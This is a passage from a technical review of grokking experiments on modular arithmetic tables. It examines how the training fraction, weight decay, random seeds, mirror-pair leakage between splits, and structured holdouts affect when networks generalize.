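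Most other measurements show a steeper dependence on the training fraction. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) fits the time for modular addition to 1.09 × 10¹⁵ · r^(−7.73) + 1,443, where r is the training fraction in percent. If that formula holds down to 25%, halving the fraction from 50% multiplies the time by 12 instead of 4. For the table that combines permutations of five objects, the same paper finds an exponent of only 1.18. But Power and colleagues found that removing one percentage point of the data from the same table raised the median time by 40% to 50% when the training fraction was between 25% and 30%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 10. For addition modulo 139, *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) fits an exponential curve instead of a power law.

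In all of these, less data means a longer wait before the network generalizes, but none gives a number that carries over from one setup to another. A power law also has no critical fraction, since the network would eventually generalize from any fraction above zero. This needn't contradict the circuit-efficiency account, because Kataria's lowest fraction was 30%, and Varma and colleagues put the critical size for p = 113 below 1,500 cells, or about 12% of the table.

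### One operation, many critical fractions

The published thresholds for modular addition vary widely:

| Setup | p | Where failure gives way to success |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, original OpenAI code | 97 | about 40% |
| Singh and colleagues, at most 30,000 iterations | 107 | between 25% and 30% |
| Hu and colleagues, simple encoding | 97 | between 15% and 30% |
| Manir and Rupa, up to 600,000 steps | 97 | below 20% |
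| Zhu and colleagues | 113 | between 12% and 16% |
| Varma and colleagues, trained to convergence | 113 | below 12% |

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the change occurs at a training fraction between 40% and 45%. Some of the spread arises because the critical fraction varies with the modulus p, but even the three rows for p = 97 differ by a factor of two.

The second row comes from *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025). Their one-layer transformer generalized from 30% of the table but not from 25% or less, and they describe generalization below that point as "impossible". Manir and Rupa's runs suggest a simpler explanation, which is that training stopped too early. All ten of their main networks generalized from 20% of the table, but the fastest needed 32,000 steps. Under Singh and colleagues' limit of 30,000, all ten would have counted as memorizing. Singh and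 colleagues used a different modulus and loss function, so their networks might have failed even with more steps, but the limit was too short to tell.

Singh and colleagues' own main experiment also shows that the threshold can move. They first trained a network on 35% of the table for p = 113 until it generalized. They then used it as the teacher for a new network, the student, which was learning addition modulo 107. In this method, called distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs, as well as to predict the correct answer. The researchers took those probabilities from the position of the operation sign, hoping to pass on something about addition in general. With the teacher's help, students generalized from 25% and from 20% of the table, with or without weight decay.

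Distillation shows that the student network could represent the general solution and could learn it from 20% of the table with a better training signal, so the earlier failures were not due to its design. It doesn't show that 20% of the table is enough by itself, because the student received more information than its 2,290 training cells contain.

Weight decay moves the threshold without adding training examples. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), all transformers trained with weight decay on 40% of the table for p = 97 generalized within 6,000 steps. Without weight decay, some needed more than 500,000. If training stopped between those two points, every network with weight decay would appear to generalize, while some without it would appear to memorize, even though all trained on the same share of the table.

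Truong, Truong and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. After memorization, weight decay shrinks the squared weight norm V at a roughly constant percentage rate, and the network generalizes when V reaches a certain level V*. The delay is then

log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ),

where V_mem is the value at memorization and κ corrects for the training method (about 0.24 for their one-layer transformers). Halving the weight decay should double the delay. With constants from a single setting, the formula predicted 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%.

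*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports how weight decay affected networks trained on addition and multiplication together with an even split. Cutting weight decay to a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.1, delayed generalization on addition by about a factor of six, from step 16,000 to step 98,000. Halving it from 1.0 to 0.5 had much less effect, from 13,000 to 16,000, so the time to generalize isn't inversely proportional to weight decay when weight decay is strong. Without weight decay, the networks never generalized. Weight decay can therefore change the critical dataset size that an experimenter measures even if, as Varma and colleagues predict, it doesn't change the true one.

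More weight decay isn't always better. On the same 1,882 cells, Manir and Rupa's four-layer perceptron memorized but did not generalize within 400,000 steps when weight decay was 0.00001, and it generalized in all three runs at 0.001. At 0.002 it couldn't fit its training cells.

Networks trained without weight decay can fail to generalize because of rounding. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained perceptrons on 40% of the table for p = 113. The usual loss compares e raised to the correct answer's score with the sum of e raised to each answer's score. The standard number format stores about seven significant digits, so once the correct score is about 16 higher than each of the others, adding the other terms no longer changes the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the correct answers stop contributing to training.

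Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, and the same networks then generalized from the same 40% of the data without weight decay. Their weights grew as they generalized, which is hard to reconcile with the view that generalization requires shrinking weights. With larger training sets, networks using the usual loss made some progress before rounding errors stopped them. Limited numerical precision therefore caused part of the failure at 40% that looks like a lack of data.

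*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) goes furthest in holding the data fixed. All of its 7,560 runs used the same 368 of the 529 cells for p = 23, about 70%, and differed only in learning rate and weight decay. The split was unusual in that it kept or withheld all cells with the same difference a − b together. Even with the training fraction fixed, some runs memorized, some grokked, some never fitted the training cells, and others fitted them but later lost accuracy on them, in one case falling from 95% to 20%.

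### Fractions and thresholds in recent papers

Researchers often choose the fraction with a particular kind of curve in mind. Manir and Rupa use 20% because, they write, networks trained on more data generalize without the characteristic delay. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026), which tests a new training method, uses 60% at p = 97 and leaves out weight decay to lengthen the stage before generalization. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, use 70% at p = 113 and control the delay by scaling the starting weights. Multipliers above about 0.4 gave delayed generalization, and smaller ones gave a steady rise.

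Delays can therefore appear even at fractions where Hu and colleagues saw almost none. The delay also depends on network size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) predicts that it sets in at the size where memorizing and generalizing take equal time. The paper tested fractions from 0.3 to 0.7 with five moduli, but could determine both the predicted and the observed size in only 14 of 25 cases, few of them at the larger fractions.

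The training fraction also changes how much of the table a network must fill in to count as having "generalized". At 20% of the table for p = 97, it must fill in four unseen cells for every training cell, compared with fewer than one for every two at 70%. A method that brings quick generalization at 60% or 70% may have no effect at 20%, so comparing step counts across papers that use different fractions is weak evidence of which method is better.

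The accuracy that counts as success also varies. *Layerwise LQR* requires 95% and Manir and Rupa 99%, while Manning-Coe and colleagues require only that a network come within 5% of its own best held-out accuracy. Manir and Rupa's example run levelled off at 99.35%, so it would have counted as a failure under a threshold of 99.5%. But such cases are rare when accuracy rises steeply. In Kataria's experiment, 301 runs passed 85% and 287 passed 99%, so raising the threshold from 85% to 99% changed the verdict on only 14 of the 356 completed runs. Changing the step limit or weight decay affects the verdict far more.

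### One split, many seeds

Random splits differ even when the training fraction is fixed. With 20% of the table for p = 97, the average row has 19 training cells, but a typical random split has about 10 in its emptiest row and 29 in its fullest. The counts for each column and each answer vary by a similar amount. This variation may make some splits harder than others.

Manir and Rupa use a single split, which makes their comparisons fair because no network gets easier cells than another. But their five seeds change only the random starting weights, so if that split were unusually hard, every run would be affected and the difficulty would look like an effect of the 20% fraction. Truong and colleagues drew a new split for each seed in the experiments that held the weight norm fixed. This covers more splits but mixes the effect of the cells with the effect of the starting weights. Training several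 networks on each of several splits would separate the two.

The starting weights alone can decide whether a network appears to memorize or generalize. In one setup, Manir and Rupa trained a two-layer perceptron on the same 1,882 cells with five different seeds. Four runs generalized, after 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000 steps, and the fifth had not done so after 400,000, so a paper with one seed could have reported any of these results.

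*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports the share of seeds that succeed. The experiments use a transformer with only 11,856 weights, and a run succeeds if its held-out accuracy ever reaches 70%. On one task, ((a + b)(c + d)) mod 10, three of ten seeds succeeded with 20% of the possible inputs in training. A test with three seeds at the same fraction produced no successes, which suggests a firm threshold above 20%, but if the true success rate is 30%, three runs in a row will fail about a third of the time.

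Near the threshold, two runs with the same seed can end differently. Ootani reran 300 networks with the same data, starting weights and order of training, changing only the number of processor threads. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects rounding. The verdict flipped in 49 of the 300 runs, about as often to success as to failure, and the overall success rate showed no detectable change.

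## Mirror pairs shared between training and test

The cells (a, b) and (b, a) of an addition table hold the same answer, because the order of the operands doesn't matter. A random split often puts one cell of such a mirror pair in the training set and the other in the test set. In the p = 5 table with thirteen training cells, the test cell at row 3, column 4 has its mirror in training at row 4, column 3, which holds a 2. Anyone who knows that order doesn't matter can copy the 2 without adding anything, and can fill four of the twelve test cells this way.

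On any table, the mirror of a held-out cell is in training with probability about α, the training fraction. The exceptions are the p diagonal cells, such as (3, 3), which are their own mirrors. The share of held-out cells with a mirror in training is therefore about α(1 − 1/p).

### The mirror-lookup baseline

A program could store the training cells in a list and, when asked for a held-out cell (a, b), copy the answer from (b, a) if it is in the list and guess otherwise. With an even split at p = 97, about 48 of the 4,704 held-out cells lie on the diagonal. Half of the other 4,656 have their mirror in training, so the program copies 2,328 answers correctly. Guessing on the rest adds about 24 more. The program scores 50% without doing any arithmetic, whereas guessing alone would score 1%.

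This baseline rises with the training fraction, and at high fractions it reaches the thresholds researchers use to judge whether a network has generalized. At Kataria's largest training fraction, 97%, the lookup program would score 96% on addition modulo 113 and pass the 95% threshold.

The baseline can also cause grokking to be mistaken for comprehension. Tian and colleagues separate the two by whether held-out accuracy has reached 50% when the network memorizes the training set. With 60% of the table in training, a network that had only memorized its training cells and learned to ignore the order of the inputs would already score about 56% on the held-out cells. Even if it learned addition much later, it would still count as comprehension under this rule.

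Descriptions of splits don't always make the overlap clear. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trains on sums written out as text and uses a "disjoint-pair" split to prevent the model from memorizing pairs. It shuffles all 9,409 ordered pairs for p = 97 and divides them in half. No ordered pair appears in both halves, but about 2,330 of the 4,705 test pairs have their mirror in training.

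### When networks learn that order doesn't matter

Some networks always give the same output for both orders of a pair. Manir and Rupa's perceptrons do because they add the two embeddings. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) also uses a perceptron that combines the embeddings symmetrically, for p = 113.

Manir and Rupa's example run shows the effect. After the network had memorized its 1,882 training cells, held-out accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps before it rose. That level is well above chance, which is 1%, although they describe it as "near chance". A random split of that size should leave about 1,490 of the 7,527 held-out cells, or 19.8%, with a mirror in training, give or take about 20 cells. The network was therefore getting those cells right, as it had to, and almost none of the others.

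A transformer with position information has to learn that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained a one-block transformer on a random 20% of the table for p = 113, using an unusual update rule in which most weights move a fixed distance at each step. When the network first got every training cell right, it had already begun to copy answers from mirrors. It was right on 28% of the held-out cells with a mirror in training and 0.06% of the others, which is worse than chance.

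An earlier experiment found a network learning commutativity much later. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the same table. Their "abelian test" checks how often the network's answer to a + b matches its answer to b + a on the training cells. Under standard training, the network didn't respect the commutative law on these cells until it grokked, though one might expect it to learn the law first, since the law is only part of addition.

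A network that has memorized its training cells gives the same answer for a training cell and its mirror only if it gets the mirror right. About 30% of the mirrors are also training cells, so they match automatically. The rest of the score is accuracy on held-out cells whose mirrors are in training, which Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also measured. The two results show that the timing depends on how the network is trained. They don't conflict outright, because 28% is far from full commutativity.

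When Tan and Huang added random noise to the embeddings during training, the network followed the commutative law soon after it had memorized the training cells, and it generalized sooner. Penalizing differences between the scores for a + b and b + a sped up generalization even more. They conclude that learning the commutative law explains the speed-up. But the penalty also passes each training answer on to the mirror cell, so the network in effect receives answers for about 51% of the table instead of 30%. More data usually shortens the delay before generalization anyway.

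### Keeping mirror pairs together

An experimenter can remove the overlap by putting both cells of every mirror pair on the same side of the split. Tian and colleagues did this with a slightly modified version of the two-layer transformer from the original grokking setup. They trained it on half of the table for p = 97 for 150,000 epochs, without weight decay. With an ordinary random split, the network memorized its training cells by about epoch 1,000 and later reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest. When mirror cells stayed together, held-out accuracy remained low and held-out loss didn't fall. They repeated this with ten random seeds and different splits, and none of the runs generalized.

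The removal of test cells whose mirrors were in training can't explain this failure by itself. Under the random split, a network that only copied mirrors would have scored about 50%. The actual network got nearly everything right, including the roughly 2,376 held-out cells whose answers it couldn't copy. Without the copyable cells, its test accuracy would still have been close to 100%. So the new split must have made training less useful as well as making the test harder.

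Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information each split provides. Once a network has learned that the order of the operands doesn't matter, the second cell of a mirror pair adds no information. Both splits have the same number of training cells, but the random split covers about 3,540 distinct unordered pairs of operands, while the split that keeps mirrors together covers only about 2,380.

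They also used the failed runs to test two supposed signs of grokking. Sudden spikes in the training loss, known as slingshots, often accompany grokking, but they appeared in the failed runs too. Some Fourier frequencies also stood out in the failed networks' weights, though much less clearly than in the networks that generalized. Tian and colleagues regard this as a misleading sign of progress. But it could be real, slow progress, since Nanda and colleagues' network built most of its Fourier solution before its held-out loss fell. Without weight decay, other transformers have needed more than 500,000 steps to generalize from a random 40% of the table. The ten runs failed within 150,000 epochs, so longer training or some weight decay might have changed the result.

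### Symmetry-aware coverage

Tian and colleagues propose counting how much of the table the training cells cover once order is ignored. A pair of operands is covered if at least one of its two cells is in training. For a random split, the expected coverage follows from two cases. A cell on the diagonal, which makes up a share 1/p of the table, is covered with probability α. Any other cell is covered unless it and its mirror are both held out, which happens with probability (1 − α)². This gives

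coverage = α/p + (1 − 1/p)(2α − α²).

The formula gives the share of cells covered, while the paper's formal definition counts unordered pairs, which gives the diagonal slightly more weight. At p = 97, the two differ by less than 0.003.

In a second set of runs, Tian and colleagues kept half the table in training but varied the same-partition ratio r, the share of mirror pairs whose two cells are on the same side of the split. A ratio of 100% is the split that failed, and a random split gives about 50%. Half of the pairs kept together are in training, and every divided pair has one cell in training, so coverage, the share of pairs with at least one cell in training, is about r/2 + (1 − r), or 1 − r/2.

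All but one of the paper's coverage figures closely follow this formula. For ratios of 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 50%, the paper lists 0.500, 0.550, 0.599, 0.648 and 0.747. For 60% it lists 0.680, but the formula gives 0.70, or 0.698 with the diagonal included. Random variation can't explain the gap, because the number of training cells and the ratio together determine the number of covered cells. A coverage of 0.680 would need a ratio of about 64%, so either the figure is wrong or the split differed slightly from the one described.

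Correcting the figure makes the two experiments agree better:

| Split at p = 97 | Training cells | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the table, r = 100% | 4,705 | 0.500 | no generalization |
| Random 40% | 3,764 | 0.637 | no complete grokking |
| Half the table, r = 70% | about 4,705 | 0.648 | no complete grokking |
| Random 45% | 4,234 | 0.695 | grokking |
| Half the table, r = 60% | about 4,705 | 0.698 (listed as 0.680) | grokking |
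| Random 50% | 4,705 | 0.747 | grokking |

In both experiments, grokking starts at a coverage between about 0.65 and 0.70. The number of training cells doesn't predict the results nearly as well, since 4,234 random cells were enough and 4,705 cells with r = 70% were not. The steps between settings are coarse, so the true thresholds could still differ by several points.

Measured by coverage, the original failure was the expected result. Training on 50% of the table with all mirror pairs kept together gives a coverage of 0.5, the same as a random split that trains on about 29%. That is well below this network's critical fraction, since it fell short even with a random 40%. The threshold is specific to this setup rather than to the table, however, because Manir and Rupa's networks generalized with a coverage of only about 0.36.

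Coverage may also explain a pattern in the first grokking paper. Power and colleagues found that operations whose answer stays the same when the operands are swapped, such as x + y and x² + y², tended to need less training data than similar operations without that symmetry, such as x − y and x/y. They suspected this was partly due to the architecture, because a transformer can easily learn a symmetric operation by ignoring the positions of its inputs. A network that does so learns the answers to two cells from one training example whenever the mirror isn't already in training. It can't copy answers directly this way for subtraction, because swapping the operands changes the sign of the answer.

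Networks can grok without shared mirror answers, though these may reduce the amount of data that addition needs. In the famous division run, the network trained on a random half of the table, where mirror cells hold equal answers only if a = b or a + b = 97.

### Using one triangle of the table

Another way to remove mirror pairs is to discard one cell of each. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, kept only the cells with b ≥ a, which form a triangle. Their two-layer network with squared activations, at p = 53, grokked when trained on half of the full table. When it was trained on half of the triangle, its test accuracy peaked at 85%, and changing the activation function or adding a third layer made little difference. It generalized when trained on 80% of the triangle.

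The triangle has only 1,431 cells, compared with 2,809 in the full table, so the failure might simply reflect a smaller dataset. To check this, Salah and Yevick raised the modulus to 75, which gives a triangle of 2,850 cells. Training on half of it raised test accuracy substantially, though not to 100%. Dataset size therefore accounts for part of the failure, but the larger modulus also changes the task.

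Coverage fits the results at p = 53 well. Half of the full table covers about 75% of the operand pairs, and 80% of the triangle covers 80%. Both splits succeeded, even though the triangle split had only 1,145 training cells and the full-table split had about 1,404. The split that used half of the triangle covers 50% of the pairs, and it failed.

Using only the triangle removes mirror pairs, but it also makes some numbers much rarer as the first operand. Every number is the first operand equally often in the full table, whereas in the triangle 0 is the first operand in 53 cells and 52 in only one. Because the network receives a and b in separate parts of its input, what it learns about 52 as a second operand doesn't automatically carry over to 52 as a first operand. Some of the missing 15% may come from the rows and columns with few cells.

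Salah and Yevick also removed the pairs whose operands differ by 1, 2, 5 or 8. This had no effect on grokking in the full table, but it mattered in the triangle, where the mirror cells were already gone. There, the network failed with half of the cells in training but reached 98.4% with 80%.

### Equal coverage with and without shared mirrors

A cleaner test of coverage holds it constant and varies whether training and test share mirror pairs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan made this comparison at p = 61, where there are 1,891 unordered pairs. They trained ten one-block transformers on a random 33% of the table, and ten more with the same starting weights on 55% of the table in a mirror-free split, where both cells of a pair are either in training or in test.

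| | Random split, 33% | Mirror-free split, 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Training cells | 1,227 | 2,046 |
| Distinct operand pairs in training | 1,021–1,039 | 1,038–1,043 |
| Held-out cells with a mirror in training | 798–827 of 2,494 | none |
| Median step at which accuracy on cells without a mirror in training passes 10% | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| The same for 50% | 3,500 | 4,300 |
| The same for 90% | 5,400 | 7,600 |
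| Final accuracy on all held-out cells | 99.4–99.9% | 98.99–99.7% |

The mirror-free networks had two-thirds more training cells, but they began to generalize at almost the same time as the others. If every cell counted equally, that much extra data should have cut the time to generalize to about a third, according to Kataria's formula for perceptrons. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan conclude that the number of distinct pairs appears to determine when generalization starts.

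A run on a mirror-free split at 33% supports the same conclusion. The split contained only 622 distinct pairs, and the network didn't generalize within 15,000 steps. This was a single exploratory run, stopped at half the maximum length of the others, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups of ten.

Coverage doesn't explain the whole curve, because the mirror-free networks took 2,200 steps longer to reach 90% even though they had seen at least as many distinct pairs. Splitting the two orders of a pair between training and test, or the particular pairs included, seems to help a network reach 90% sooner. But all twenty networks ended at about 99% or higher, so a network can generalize without any mirror pairs shared between training and test if it has seen enough distinct pairs.

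In the random split, the network learned held-out cells with a mirror in training much earlier than the other held-out cells. It had learned 90% of the cells with a mirror by step 520 in eight of the ten runs, and by steps 711 and 1,615 in the other two. Accuracy on the remaining held-out cells typically passed 10% only around step 1,800. A single accuracy curve for all held-out cells would rise early to about a third, then start rising again more than a thousand steps later.

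These early gains changed the result for half of the runs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested whether networks can generalize while their training loss isn't falling. Among other conditions, a run passed only if at least 75% of the rise in held-out accuracy from 10% to 90% happened during such a period. By the time the period began, copying had already raised overall held-out accuracy to between 27% and 34%. A network that starts the period at 30% has exactly 75% of the rise left, so small differences in the number of copied cells decided whether a run passed. Five networks passed, with shares of 75% to 79%, and five failed, with shares of 69% to 74%. When the researchers counted only the held-out cells without a mirror in training, all ten passed.

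## Withholding whole operands, answers or regions of the table

A random split almost never withholds a number completely. With 20% of the table for p = 97 in training, the chance that at least one row has no training cells is about 4 in 100 million. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan rely on this kind of coverage to prove that held-out accuracy can rise from zero to almost 100% when each cell is put in training with probability 4/5 and the starting weights are specially constructed. Their proof covers only splits in which every row, column and answer has training cells. Nearly all random splits meet this condition for large primes, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a number that never occurs in training.

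A structured holdout, such as a whole row, every cell with a certain answer, or a square block, can remove that coverage. Low held-out accuracy means something different in each case, because only some of these holdouts leave the network without trained weights for the withheld symbols.

### Numbers that never occur in training

Suppose a network trains on the table for p = 5 with rows 3 and 4 withheld. The joined one-hot vectors have ten entries, and the first layer has a column of weights for each. The entries for "first operand is 3" and "first operand is 4" are 0 in every training cell, so their two columns of weights never affect an output during training and receive no gradient from the training cells.

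If we repeat the training from the same starting weights but with these two columns swapped, training proceeds as before, and the second network ends up identical to the first except for the swap. It gives 4 + b the answer that the first network gives 3 + b. When the starting weights are random, both starting points are equally likely. Averaged over starting weights, the network is therefore as likely to give any particular answer to 3 + b as to 4 + b. Because the right answers differ, its chances of being right on the two cells add up to at most 1.

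Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, prove this as a general lemma. It covers fully connected networks with concatenated one-hot inputs, a single number as output, and starting weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. It holds for any number of training steps and for several training methods, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Training doesn't find weights that handle unseen symbols correctly, even though such weights exist. The lemma concerns inputs made entirely of unseen symbols, but the swap also works when only one operand is unseen and when the network produces p scores. The result describes an average over starting weights. In a single run, the network may well give different answers to 3 + b and 4 + b, but that difference comes from the random starting weights, not from the table.

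With m missing rows, the same argument limits the expected accuracy on them to 1/m. In each column, the m withheld cells have m different right answers, but the network gives any particular answer with the same probability in all m cells. For ten missing rows at p = 97, the limit is 10%, compared with about 1% for guessing among all the answers. Someone who knows only that the table is a Latin square can reach 10% by guessing among the ten answers missing from each column. An idealized Fourier network would do no better than guessing among all p answers, because a random input vector would give it a random angle on each circle, making every answer equally likely.

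Weight decay makes missing numbers even harder to tell apart, because it shrinks their unused weights and no training example counteracts the shrinkage. With the settings Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used for their p = 113 transformer, an unused embedding would lose 0.1% of its length at each step and have less than 1% left after 5,000 steps. The network would then compute nearly the same scores for every missing number.

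Failure on unseen numbers doesn't show whether the network has a general rule for the numbers it was trained on. Suppose again that p = 97, with ten rows withheld and a random half of the other 8,439 cells used for training. A network that adds perfectly in the 87 remaining rows gets all 4,219 of their held-out cells right, plus, on average, at most 97 of the 970 cells in the withheld rows. Its overall held-out accuracy is about 83% at best, so it would count as memorizing under both Tian and colleagues' rule and Liu and colleagues' rule. Reporting accuracy separately for the seen and unseen rows would avoid this mistake.

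When only one row is missing, there is no second unseen number to swap with the missing one, so the argument sets no limit. One could even fill in the row by elimination, since each column lacks exactly one answer. But a network can fit the training cells without elimination, and the data still don't affect the weights for the missing number. There appear to be no published experiments that withhold whole rows from a modular table.

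### Why unseen symbols work in other tasks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that some transformers can handle symbols that never occurred in training. In one task, the network has to label two symbols as the same or different. It trains on pairs such as AA, BB and AB, and then has to classify CC and CD. A very wide one-layer transformer succeeds if it is trained on enough varied examples, even when training adjusts only its last layer, but a fully connected network fails.

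Unlike swapping C and D in that task, swapping two numbers in an addition table changes the right answer. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) state in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that relabelling leaves a task unchanged only if it preserves the fixed relations between symbols that the task depends on. If addition modulo p uses the same symbols for operands and answers, the only relabellings that preserve it multiply every number by a nonzero constant. For p = 5, these are 4 of the 120 possible relabellings, and none of them swaps only two numbers. Even an architecture that generally handles unseen symbols well therefore cannot determine where a new number belongs in the table.

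Numbers written in digits are a different matter, because an unseen number can then consist of familiar symbols.

### Missing from one position or from both

A number that never appears as a first operand can still appear as a second operand or an answer. Whether those appearances help depends on what the symbols have in common. The table below uses p = 97 and assumes a reasoner who knows that the table is relabelled addition but doesn't know which symbol stands for which number.

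| Withheld | Cells | What the reasoner needs to fill them in | What the network can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers in both positions | 1,840 | Operands and answers share their symbols | Untrained input weights |
| Ten numbers as first operand, separate embeddings | 970 | Both positions share their symbols | Untrained weights for the first position |
| The same ten rows, shared embeddings | 970 | Both positions share their symbols | Embeddings trained in the second position |
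| The same ten rows, embeddings added together | 970 | Both positions share their symbols | The answers to 870 of the cells |
| Ten answers | 970 | Operands and answers share their symbols | Output weights that never had a correct example |
| A 49 × 49 block of consecutive numbers | 2,401 | Nothing more | Trained weights for every operand and answer |

With ten rows missing, the reasoner can work out which ten places on the hidden circle of numbers are free, but not which symbol belongs in each. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to assign the symbols to those places. But if 41 means the same number as a row label and as a column label, the reasoner can use column 41 to work out where row 41 belongs.

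A network with separate weights for the two positions can't apply what it learns about a number in one position to the same number in the other. Zhong and colleagues use one embedding for each number in both positions, so training on column 41 would also shape the vector that the network uses for row 41. The network could then answer questions in row 41 correctly if its later layers treated the two positions alike, but nothing guarantees that they do.

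Manir and Rupa's perceptrons add the two embeddings, so swapping the operands doesn't change the network's input. If an experimenter withheld only row 41, 96 of its 97 cells would have the same input as their mirror cells in training. A network that had only memorized the training cells would score 99% on the row, even though it had never received 41 as a first operand.

Removing a number from both positions also removes these mirror cells. The number still occurs as an answer, for example in 40 + 1 = 41, but most networks in grokking experiments use separate vectors for inputs and outputs. Some language models use a single vector for both, and in such a network, training on the answer 41 would also change the input vector for 41, so the swap argument would no longer apply. It isn't clear whether this would be enough for the network to learn to add 41 to other numbers, and nobody seems to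 have tested it.

### Answers that never occur in training

Withholding every cell with the answer c removes one cell from each row and each column, so the network still trains on every operand. Someone who knows the Latin property can fill in the blanks, because c is the only answer missing from each row. With ten missing answers, the reasoner in the table above can sort the 970 blanks into ten groups of cells that share a sum, but can't tell which symbol belongs to which group without further assumptions.

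The network scores an answer c by multiplying its features for the input, φ(x), by an output vector W_c. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for an answer that never occurs in training as the average of p(c|x)·φ(x) over the training examples, plus λW_c for weight decay, where p(c|x) is the probability the network gives to c. For an answer that does occur, the gradient has another term that pulls W_c towards the features of the training cells with that answer. Without that term, training only pushes the score of c down on the training cells, so accuracy on the withheld cells may well be zero rather than the 1% expected from guessing.

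This doesn't prove that the network must fail. Suppose the features are already points on circles, as in the Fourier solution. All p points on a circle sum to zero, so the points for the other answers sum to the opposite of the point for c. Pushing W_c away from all the other points equally therefore moves it towards the point for c, where it should be. But the push weakens as the network learns to give c almost no probability, and the other answers' scores will probably stay higher than c's.

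With several missing answers, the vectors also become hard to tell apart. Lazić and colleagues prove that, for two labels i and j that never occur, one step of gradient descent gives

distance after ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²q) × distance before,

where the distance is between W_i and W_j, η is the learning rate, r is the maximum length of the feature vector, and q is the highest probability that the network gives to either label on any training example. The distance shrinks whenever r²q is smaller than λ. That eventually happens in a network with bounded features that fits its training data well, because q approaches zero.

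Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems to see the effect in practice. Each problem lists facts and rules such as "If A then B", and the network reasons step by step to decide whether a query is true. The vocabulary included 100 symbols that never occurred in training. The vectors for these symbols came to point in nearly the same direction when the last layer normalized its features, even without weight decay. The lemma doesn't cover training without weight decay, since its bound doesn't shrink when λ = 0.

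The standard transformer failed as soon as a problem contained an unseen symbol, because it had learned not to output such symbols. The researchers tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Result with unseen symbols |
|---|---|
| An extra attention mechanism that copies symbols from the input | Worked when only the query was new and training had used many different symbols; failed when all the symbols were new |
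| Embeddings frozen at their random starting values | All models generalized, and those with copying were more accurate |
| Embeddings reinitialized every 100 steps | Worked with enough different training symbols, with copying, or with both |

When reinitialization stopped after 10,000 steps, the standard transformer lost its ability to generalize. Most of the models with copying kept it, although the vectors for the unseen symbols had become similar again.

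These remedies keep unseen symbols distinct and make them available as outputs. That is enough for logic problems because each problem includes the relations between its symbols, but an addition table doesn't include them. Frozen vectors for 41 and 42 would differ, but they wouldn't encode that 42 comes after 41. Copying a symbol from the input gives the right sum only when one operand is 0.

### Blocks with no missing symbols

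An experimenter can also withhold a region of the table while keeping every operand and answer in the training set. For addition modulo p = 97, one such region is the 49 × 49 block in which both operands lie between 0 and 48. Each row of the block still has 48 training cells outside it, and each answer still appears in at least 48 training cells. No sum in the block exceeds 96, so none wraps around.

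The Latin property alone is enough to fill in this block. Let c = a + b be the true answer in each cell and c′ the answer in any valid completion. Each row and column of the block must contain the same answers in both completions, possibly in a different order. The sum of a·c′ over the block therefore equals the sum of a·c, and the same holds for b. Adding these two equations gives a sum of c·c′ equal to the sum of c². The sum of c′² also equals the sum of c², because both completions use each answer equally often. So the sum of (c′ − c)² is zero, and the two completions are identical.

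When a region of the table is withheld, the network still has trained weights for everything it needs, so a failure there is better evidence against a general rule than a failure on a missing row. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reruns Nanda and colleagues' grokking experiment and changes only the split. With a random 80% of the data in training, the network reached 100% accuracy. The paper compares this result with the one from its own split and concludes that the network may still need to have seen similar cases to apply the rule to test cells, even in a setup where grokking happens.

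One-hot inputs don't encode the order of the numbers, so "similar" can't mean close on the number line. Multiplying every number by 7 modulo 97 turns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 of the block into 0, 7, 14, 21 and leaves the addition table intact. Averaged over starting weights, a one-hot network must do equally well on the original block and this scattered version, so any similarity that matters must come from the structure of the table. The block also contains the mirror of every cell in it, so a network can't copy any withheld answer from a mirror cell in the training set. A failure could therefore partly reflect lower symmetry-aware coverage, as in Tian and colleagues' experiment with mirror pairs.

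The choice of holdout matters for ordinary addition too. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) reports that a baseline using only local digit rules gets every two-digit sum right in a random holdout but fails on structured holdouts.

### Whole diagonals

More evidence exists on diagonals, the sets of p cells with the same difference b − a. Each diagonal contains every number once as a and once as b and, for odd p, every answer once. Withholding some diagonals therefore reduces the training data for all symbols equally.

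Networks can generalize to diagonals that are missing from training. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, some networks did so at p = 23 after training on 16 of the 23 diagonals. Salah and Yevick's networks also grokked when trained on every pair in the table except those with one of four differences, but the excluded pairs make up only about 7% of the table.

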